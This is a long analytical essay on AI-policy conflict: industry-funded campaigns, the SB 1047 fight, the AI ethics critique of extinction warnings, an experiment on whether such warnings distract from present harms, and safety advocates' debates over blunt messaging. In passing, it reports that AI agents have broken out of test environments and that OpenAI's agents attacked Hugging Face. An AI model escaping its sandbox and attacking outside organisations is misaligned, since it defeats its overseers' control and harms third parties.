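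These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that either network controls public opinion. But a politician may still drop a bill for fear of millions of dollars in attack advertisements, whether or not the advertisements would work. Secrecy makes this harder to judge. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

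### Ten thousand posts

No one can tell from campaign donations who was behind the posts attacking safety advocates in September 2026. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, tried to find out. His nonprofit presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025, so he belongs to the side the posts attacked.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the case against AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is connected with the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a while but rose sharply after Coxon resigned on 8 September. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen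 Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, or advocacy groups such as Leading the Future. Others belonged to commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as corporate hype.

The analysis gives good evidence that people with a financial or political interest helped to spread the attacks. It can't show what share of all critics these people made up, because Johnston chose accounts that were already pushing the message. The sudden rise in attacks doesn't prove that anyone organised it, either. Coxon's thread had just drawn well over 100 million views, and critics who had never spoken to each other could easily have replied to it in the same week. Johnston didn't count posts by people who agreed with Coxon, but those surely rose as well.

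Conservative writers made the same mistake about Coxon. On 11 September Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, presented Coxon's resignation as the orchestrated launch of a panic. Sympathisers had shared Coxon's thread quickly, but that is no better proof of a plot than the sudden rise in attacks on AI safety. Better evidence of coordination would be a contract, a shared draft or instructions about what to post. The *Wall Street Journal* had its article ready before Coxon posted, so by that standard there is more evidence that he planned his publicity than that his critics planned theirs.

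### SB 1047

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 shows more clearly how interested parties treat the facts, because anyone can compare their claims with the bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The version the legislature passed in August applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included a weapon that causes mass casualties and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage.

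Both sides had wealthy backers. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that had received millions of dollars from Moskovitz's foundation. Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how somebody might misuse their software. This was false, though early versions of the bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which can bring up to four years in prison in California. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a developer could have gone to jail for lying to the state but not for an honest mistake. In August Wiener removed the perjury clause, which left the bill with no criminal penalties.

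Opponents also argued that the bill would destroy open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and alter. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the bill's "kill switch" and argued that developers would be "much more hesitant" to write code and collaborate if they feared losing the programs they built on. By the time she wrote this in August, the shutdown rule covered only copies under the original developer's control. Her objection about liability was stronger. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over altered versions, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on the changes, so a company might sensibly decide not to publish a model it couldn't recall.

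The bill's supporters were somewhat misleading too. Wiener said that he was only asking the large laboratories to do what they had already promised. They had promised to test their models for serious dangers, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but they were free to abandon those promises. Under the bill, California's attorney general could have sued them. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing, that is $10 million and then $30 million. Fair or not, these penalties went well beyond what the companies had promised. Supporters were more accurate when they told small startups not to worry, since few could afford to train a model large enough to be covered.

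Both sides also questioned each other's finances. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-writes its newsletter, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools. He gave up his stake after critics said he stood to profit from the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's new company. Both connections were worth disclosing, but neither was evidence of what the shutdown clause covered.

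Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of this campaign. If safety rules were meant to protect the largest companies, those companies should have wanted the bill, but most of them fought it. Anthropic offered to support it if Wiener made changes, and after he made many of them, the company judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes it asked for mostly loosened the rules for everyone, which makes it unlikely that it was trying to burden competitors. Opponents had warned for months that the bill would hurt small developers, but when Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, he complained that it concentrated on the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

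### Why it matters who paid

Someone who is paid to say something may say it whether or not it is true, so a listener who learns of the payment should give the statement less weight. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then an expert calls it dangerous. If such an expert gives that warning about 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, the listener's estimate should rise to 63%. If the listener then learns that the expert would have given the warning whatever the facts, the estimate should return to 30%. It should not fall below 30%, because a warning that would have been given anyway is not evidence of safety. Sacks went further by treating the funding of the alarm as a reason to think there was little to be alarmed about. Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people thinking a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

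The same reasoning applies in defence of the industry's allies. Andreessen Horowitz's investments were a good reason to read SB 1047 before repeating the claim about jail, but the bill's wording showed that the claim was false. If the bill had made honest mistakes a crime, the claim would have been true regardless of the firm's investments.

*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026), published on 21 September 2026, attacked METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, partly because its chief executive has argued for open borders and because it works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither fact bears on whether METR measures AI models correctly. Other researchers can repeat a measurement if METR publishes its methods. They have much less to repeat when someone warns of a danger that nobody has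 yet learned to measure, and a listener may then have little to judge the warning by except who is speaking and who pays them.

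## The view that talk of extinction hides present harms

Critics from AI ethics usually also argue that warnings of extinction benefit the companies that build AI. They make three independent claims, which people often conflate. The first is that talk of extinction advertises AI by making it sound immensely powerful. The second is that the fear of extinction comes from a cluster of ideologies with roots in eugenics. The third is that talk of extinction takes attention and money from people whom AI is already harming. Only the claim about attention has been tested in a large experiment.

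### From Google to the pause letter

Much of the bitterness goes back to an early warning about language models. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They warned that large language models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudice from their training text and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for doing so, and in an email to colleagues she criticised how the company treated women and minorities. By early December she no longer worked there. Google said that she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research, while Gebru says Google fired her. The company dismissed her co-author Margaret Mitchell the following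 February.

Bristow and colleagues record a grievance that grew from cases like this. Ethics researchers complain that companies punished people for raising present harms, then invested in work on the more distant dangers that safety researchers talk about, or at least professed concern about them. Experts worried about distraction before ChatGPT was released. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, they thought that stories about superintelligence might draw people away from pressing issues.

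The Future of Life Institute cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in its 2023 pause letter. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, responded on 31 March with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted people to discuss the harms of worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their models produce, and a say for the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms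 right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

They were a little unfair in saying that the letter addressed none of these harms. It included questions about propaganda and lost jobs, and they approved of its line that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But the letter proposed nothing for workers with trauma or artists whose pictures companies had taken.

That July, Bender objected to journalists who described a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In a passage that OODA Loop reprinted, she pointed out that the word implies something that "once was a whole". She was right about the history, since the two fields had separate origins. By then the critique had support well outside AI ethics. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, had stated that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

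### Extinction as advertising

The writer Ioan Marc Jones uses the word "criti-hype" for "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* explains how this might work. AI companies need huge and continuous investment in computing power. They justify the expense with the promise of human-level AI, which has become "the argument to end all other arguments", even against objections about the climate. Warnings of extinction also help justify it, because they make flawed systems sound all-powerful and encourage a race to keep the technology from China. Bristow and colleagues add that such warnings help companies recruit staff, and can keep regulators busy with future machines while questions about copyright and surveillance go unaddressed.

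Bristow and colleagues note that well-meaning academics may serve corporate interests without intending to. Gebru was harsher, telling TIME that people like to imagine a sentient machine with "no humans involved", and that this is part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on", meaning the industry's dependence on badly paid workers.

Left-wing writers applied the argument to Jacob Coxon within days of his resignation in September 2026. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called his kind of warning a "tried-and-true way to build market hype". Some of her readers had written that they could not see what a company gains by saying its industry may kill everyone. Four days later, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that companies do gain, because a technology that could destroy humanity is also "a machine worth sinking a massive share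 of society’s resources into". In November, Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asked whether the whole story was "a massive marketing scheme". When Anthropic's shares began trading later that month, Bender told KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) that "we need our regulators paying attention to the real harms".

The evidence for the advertising claim is thin. Jacobin correctly observes that the warnings have not hurt business, but investors may have bought shares because the products sell, despite the warnings. The claim also fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, or Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. And a company can profit from an accurate warning. AI Now Institute's case depends on the systems being much weaker than the warnings suggest. The institute cites a survey from early 2025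 in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce human-level AI. The survey was reasonable to cite then, but it is less reassuring now that AI agents have broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies.

The critics have a stronger case when they complain about journalism. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes how Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, also faults reporters for repeating such figures without asking what supports them. Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People who train AI models know a good deal about what the models can do, but that does not make them authorities on how governments would respond to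 a rogue one. Ball then says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities, but critics need to address the probabilities too, because if the risk really were 10%, it would matter a great deal whoever had framed the discussion.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they were writing a paper on the ideas behind AI, and that listing every movement each influential person belonged to had become unmanageable. The letters stand for:

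- transhumanism, the wish to enhance human beings radically through technology
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses humans
- cosmism, in its modern form a programme for colonising and re-engineering the universe
- rationalism, an effort to reason as well as possible
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future

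Gebru and Torres begin their argument with eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change the population by controlling who had children. Some also developed transhumanism, the hope of creating something superior to humans, and from the 1970s genetic engineering and other technologies made this seem more practical. Gebru and Torres argue that people with this hope then turned to artificial general intelligence to achieve it. They believe the old prejudices survive in the movement and lead to systems "that harm marginalized groups and centralize power", as Gebru's research institute, DAIR, puts it on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. On this view, doomers and accelerationists belong to the same movement, since both want a future of digital minds spread through space and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone first.

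Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, goes further and calls the field's aims, as traditionally conceived, "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres reads "existential risk", a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, as covering anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia. On this reading, never building superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe, and an "aligned" AI would be one that delivers the utopia, in which posthumans might replace people like us.

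Torres spent years in this movement, and its history helps to explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, and why some people who feared AI founded companies to build it. But the origin of a fear does not settle whether it is justified. A person can worry about losing control of AI without wanting to colonise space, and most of those who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence had probably never heard of cosmism. Bristow and colleagues report the objection that the acronym lumps distinct ideas together, and note that even its proponents are unsure how many AI developers hold them. The acronym also plays down the difference between accelerationists and safety advocates, which matters a great deal in politics. Donors from the two camps, for example, funded opposite sides of the Alex Bores race.

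The argument also gives people a reason to discount a warning before examining it. Torres described the publicity for Coxon's resignation as "what appears to be a coordinated effort" among TESCREAL people, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Conservatives who suspected a Democratic operation had pointed to much the same facts.

### Do people worry less about present harms?

Gebru made a more concrete complaint about money, telling the Truthdig audience in 2023 that effective altruists had come to dominate AI funding and were "preventing me from doing my job". The broader claim is that attention is limited, so fear of extinction must leave less concern for everything else. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

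They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

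The table shows how reading about extinction changed the average ratings. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, some will seem true by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
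|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
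| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. They fell once, by 0.42 points for impact in the second experiment, which only just missed the usual threshold. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so they are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. That leaves room for a small distraction but not for a large one. (The headlines also made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the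 five-point scale. This lends the advertising claim a little support, though the participants were not choosing investments.)

Participants already worried more about immediate harms. Even those who had just read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing bias, misinformation and job losses than extinction, and thought these harms more likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health, while messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Puzzlingly, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally. People who had seriously pictured the death of everyone on Earth would surely have rated its impact higher, so many may have treated the question as a general one about bad things.

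Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the result much further, declaring of the distraction charge that "the claim simply is not true". The experiments do not support so broad a conclusion. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has had years of them. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, while editors have limited front-page space and foundations have fixed budgets. The ethics critics were mostly talking about editors, funders and legislators.

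### Newsrooms, budgets and legislatures

Evidence on institutions is less complete. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023 than before it. This suggests that readers had not lost interest, but ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular. Counting newspaper stories about bias before and after that spring would better show what editors did.

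Grants to ethics organisations also grew. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after both open letters. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Ethics groups might have received more if nobody had talked about extinction, and they have less than the safety field, which has received hundreds of millions of dollars from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. But Moskovitz's money came through effective altruism, and without AI safety it might well have gone to work on pandemics or malaria. The funding gap therefore does not show that safety groups took money that ethics groups would have had.

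Government actions offer evidence both for and against this view. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with extinction, and the organisers said that other processes were better suited to problems like bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The paper adds that the choice between present and future harms itself reflects the concerns of rich countries. A summit can cover only a limited number of topics, so the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is more plausible for summits than for the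 public.

### Attempts to bridge the camps

Bristow and colleagues published their paper on the perceived conflict in December 2023 and revised it in September 2024. They trace much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement over whether anyone will soon build AI agents that people cannot control. Their advice includes testing disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi later did, and making different government departments responsible for different harms. They also report that some ethics researchers want the safety side to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. The subject was so sensitive that they withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name the people who commented on their drafts.

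Research in AI ethics and AI safety has more in common than the two fields' public arguments suggest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Some subjects got much attention in only one field, such as managing workers by algorithm in ethics and AI that improves itself in safety. Both fields studied how to explain what a model does, whether benchmarks measure anything useful, and how to govern AI. Their language has also grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Some of this similarity may exist only because researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools.

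Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer shared work on such problems to a truce in which each side keeps to its own field, because under a truce problems that fall between the fields get neglected. They think open hostility is even worse, because it puts off newcomers and crowds out "nuanced, mixed, or uncertain positions", which people usually hold about a risk they have only just noticed.

Members of both camps have sometimes supported the same laws, and they did not need to agree about extinction to do so. Bristow and colleagues list joint letters that asked the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, called for restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent, and sought legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. The final AI Act did cover general-purpose models. Both camps also stood to lose from the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

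The two sides may even agree about superintelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains that Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-scoped systems instead of artificial general intelligence, and the Future of Life Institute has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A law that satisfied one side might largely satisfy the other. But Gebru and her co-authors have called the institute a longtermist organisation with a "dangerous ideology", so they are unlikely to support a campaign under its name.

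## The dispute among safety advocates over blunt speech

Safety advocates who fear the same catastrophe disagree about how to warn people of it. Some want to keep tempers down and stay on good terms with both parties, because they think hostility will stop anything from getting done. Others answer that years of careful wording have made advocates sound as if they don't believe their own warnings. But "blunt" can mean saying plainly that AI may kill everyone, calling people evil, or siding with a party. An advocate can do the first without the second, and both without the third, so an argument against one kind of bluntness may not apply to the others.

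### Enmity

The broadest argument for restraint is that hostility might help cause the disaster. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the idea that talking about hatred between two groups can make it worse. Telling an uninvolved colleague that two leaders hate each other does almost no harm, but telling one of the leaders in a widely read post may do a good deal of harm, even if it is true. The post's example is a tweet in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

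Groups that expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to try than groups that expect to strike a bargain. If Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the exact opposite of whatever she wants, she has little reason to look for a deal that would suit them both. Governments and AI companies that see each other this way might use their most powerful systems against each other. Enmity could raise the risk in this way, but the post contains no evidence of how much a tweet adds to it. Hegseth and Anthropic would presumably have fallen out over surveillance and autonomous weapons whatever Yudkowsky said.

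Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that enmity is often one-sided, and that people who keep treating an enemy as a friend may lose. Another, worried about honesty, thought relations between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had gone well beyond ordinary rivalry, and that anyone planning for their companies to cooperate needed to know it. A third thought nobody would believe an advocate who feared extinction but was unwilling to call the people risking it enemies.

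One commenter proposed the sensible compromise of condemning people's actions but not their character. Researchers who are told that their work is reckless can stop doing it, but they may decide they have no reputation left to protect if they are called murderers.

### Staying out of party politics

*Promoting enmity* is about hatred between groups of any kind, but other advocates worry specifically about the divide between Democrats and Republicans. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* asks readers to imagine an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and who tweets about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay advises safety advocates to campaign for the laws they need, such as controls on computing power, and to keep quiet about housing, immigration and the Middle East. It also advises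 them to look for champions in both parties, because a cause that belongs to one party can stall for decades, as climate policy did. Advocates can follow this advice without playing down the risk of extinction.

A commenter disputed this account of the history, arguing that if people who feared AI had joined the left, they would have been warier of commercial motives, and fewer of them would have gone to work for the companies now racing each other. The essay's author answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that does not work, and that people who believe this make poor allies against AI that is too capable.

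The Future of Life Institute has tried to recruit from both sides. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed the institute's declaration. But these allies may not share the movement's worst fears, and a coalition that agrees on "accountability" may split over a particular bill.

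The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, expects a popular movement to do more harm than good, partly because it would tie reasonable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". He also doubts that a movement could control its message. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once many voters care about AI, the most popular case against it will become tied to whatever already dominates politics, such as dislike of Trump or of the old social media companies.

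Leicht's best example is the preemption bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June 2026. He writes in *The Flood* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected with Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the bill's safety provisions and linked its freeze on state laws to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, fears that other politicians will learn not to propose anything new on AI safety. He names nobody who was put off, and a group that thought the freeze dangerous had good reason to fight it. Still, a safety group attacked a politician who had offered safety advocates federal audits of the leading laboratories.

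### The case for courage

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advocates have been too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity in a process that might begin within three years.

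Soares thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an advocate who seems ashamed of a belief invites others to dismiss it. He also thinks the proposed remedy has to fit the danger, and asks why people who really thought everyone was going to die would propose a law about annual reports. He says "people can often tell when you're being fishy," and thinks voters and politicians notice the mismatch and suspect another motive.

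Soares applies this to California's SB 1047. He advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write it concluded from the veto that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too tame, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance went on talking about AI regulation as if AI were an ordinary young industry. He admits that both readings fit the facts, but his own has two weaknesses. The bill did much more than require reports, since it would have let the state sue developers who caused serious harm. And Governor Newsom vetoed it, so what Cruz and Vance understood made little difference to its fate.

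Soares has better evidence from the months before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Even the friend who had worked on SB 1047 was impressed, though the friend added that frankness might still have failed in 2023. But seven people is a very small sample, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so publicly, which suggests that blunt warnings can persuade people who are still afraid to repeat them.

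Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 tested blunt speech more fully, and both sides can cite it. Cruz, whom Soares had cited as a politician who missed the point, called the risk "scary as hell", but Trump called it a hoax six days after Coxon's thread. Cruz may have been reacting more to events than to Coxon's wording, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime.

Soares defends plain content, and he accepts that advocates who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. He could therefore agree with most of *Promoting enmity*, which mainly opposes advocates who want to go further and make building advanced AI shameful.

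### Stigma

Advocates of stigma argue that public disgust can work faster than law and reach further. If people saw AI researchers as they see arms dealers, graduates would choose other careers, investors would sell their shares, and suppliers would not want AI companies as customers. AI researchers are used to being admired and could find other well-paid work, so they might give in quickly. Revulsion at chemical weapons and human cloning also made it easier for governments to ban them. Some advocates also argue from sincerity, much as Soares does. They say that parents who believed somebody was endangering their children would denounce that person as well as offering a technical critique.

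But stigma would fall on the people most likely to give a useful warning. A commenter on *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argued that talk of evil repels AI researchers who might otherwise change their minds. Coxon's warning carried weight partly because Evan Hubinger and others inside Anthropic confirmed it within hours. If shame had already driven such people out, there would have been fewer insiders to do so. (Shame might also produce more resignations like Coxon's, so the net effect is hard to guess.)

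Advocates also cannot control how far strangers will take their language. Most prominent people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attack on his home in April 2026, but *AI populism's warning shots* notes that the reaction on Instagram was different. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes an Instagram user who asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail.

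Transformer also reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, a former television producer, a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced from a podcast on which he said that people ought to go to the AI companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. The Center, which had itself published the statement on extinction in 2023, objected because his words could sound like an instruction, not because they were frightening.

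### How much time, and how many votes

Much of this dispute depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* points out that a Republican will be president until January 2029, so the people with the shortest forecasts most need Republican help, even though those who expect dangerous AI within three years may feel there is no time to build support in both parties. Working through one party makes more sense for someone who expects a longer wait and can hope for a friendlier government. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a post from August 2026, urges advocates to spend the time until the end of 2027 finding or persuading a worried candidate in either party. One reader replied that hardly any voters name AI as their main concern, and that it would not decide many primary votes.

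People also disagree about whether one party's support is enough. Large reforms have passed that way. Democrats enacted the Affordable Care Act, the main American health insurance law, in 2010 without any Republican votes, and it survived later attempts at repeal. A party that takes up a cause brings officials, donors and voters, while an inoffensive proposal may not interest anyone.

An AI safety law would be harder to pass than the health law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats had 60 seats when the Senate passed the health law. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but they have to deal with taxes and spending, so a duty to test AI models would be difficult to fit into one. Leicht concludes that the case for AI safety must be available "in all languages", so that every legislator can explain it to their own voters. A treaty needs two-thirds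 of the Senate, so the bluntest advocates, who want an international ban, need more support from both parties than those who would settle for audits.

One party can do more in a state it controls, and both California and New York have passed AI safety laws under Democratic governments. A president can act alone by executive order, though the next president can revoke it. A party might also adopt policies that safety advocates want without sharing their fears. According to one commenter, the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed an extreme moratorium on data centres while dismissing AI itself as a bubble. That might satisfy someone who only wants AI to slow down, but it would be less useful to someone who wants legislators to recognise the next danger.

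### Which dangers move people

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which warnings people respond to by showing 18 messages to 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

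Messages about jobs scored highest overall and those about existential risk lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least with the wording. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which suggests that conservatives may listen to a catastrophic warning if it concerns national security.

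This method forces people to choose between messages, so they can't rate everything highly. But it measures each message only against the others, so one that always comes last may still persuade people. The highest-ranked theme also didn't necessarily lead people to political action. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about their jobs rarely thought of political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

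Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, give three reasons why extinction does badly as a message. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about something unlike anything they have experienced. The first reason is doubtful, because *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, held a huge audience's attention and affected policy. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, people can face the thought of mass death when they can picture how it would happen.

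A British experiment came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, reports the results. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then scored their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are presumably relative to the highest one, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on extinction. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

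The essay reports the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is loose because signing a petition is much easier than going to a march. The essay also describes an exception that matters for the argument about bluntness. The campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. A legislator who has an hour to hear the argument may respond quite differently from someone who reads a sentence on a screen.

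Sherman would start with these nearer concerns and reach the subject of extinction by what he calls "side roads". Advocates who do so need not worry much that talk of extinction will reduce concern for present harms, because Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction has that effect.

### Messengers and examples

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) examines whom people believe. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it. Engagious ran one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its summary omits the number of participants and the client's name. The client probably favoured regulation, since Engagious describes the script for safety as its own argument and the opposing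 one as "techno-optimistic".

In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people would believe those who run the AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Yet both groups supported all six policies in the script, including a "kill switch" and compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. So an advocate who wants only those policies may not need to convince anyone of the risk of extinction.

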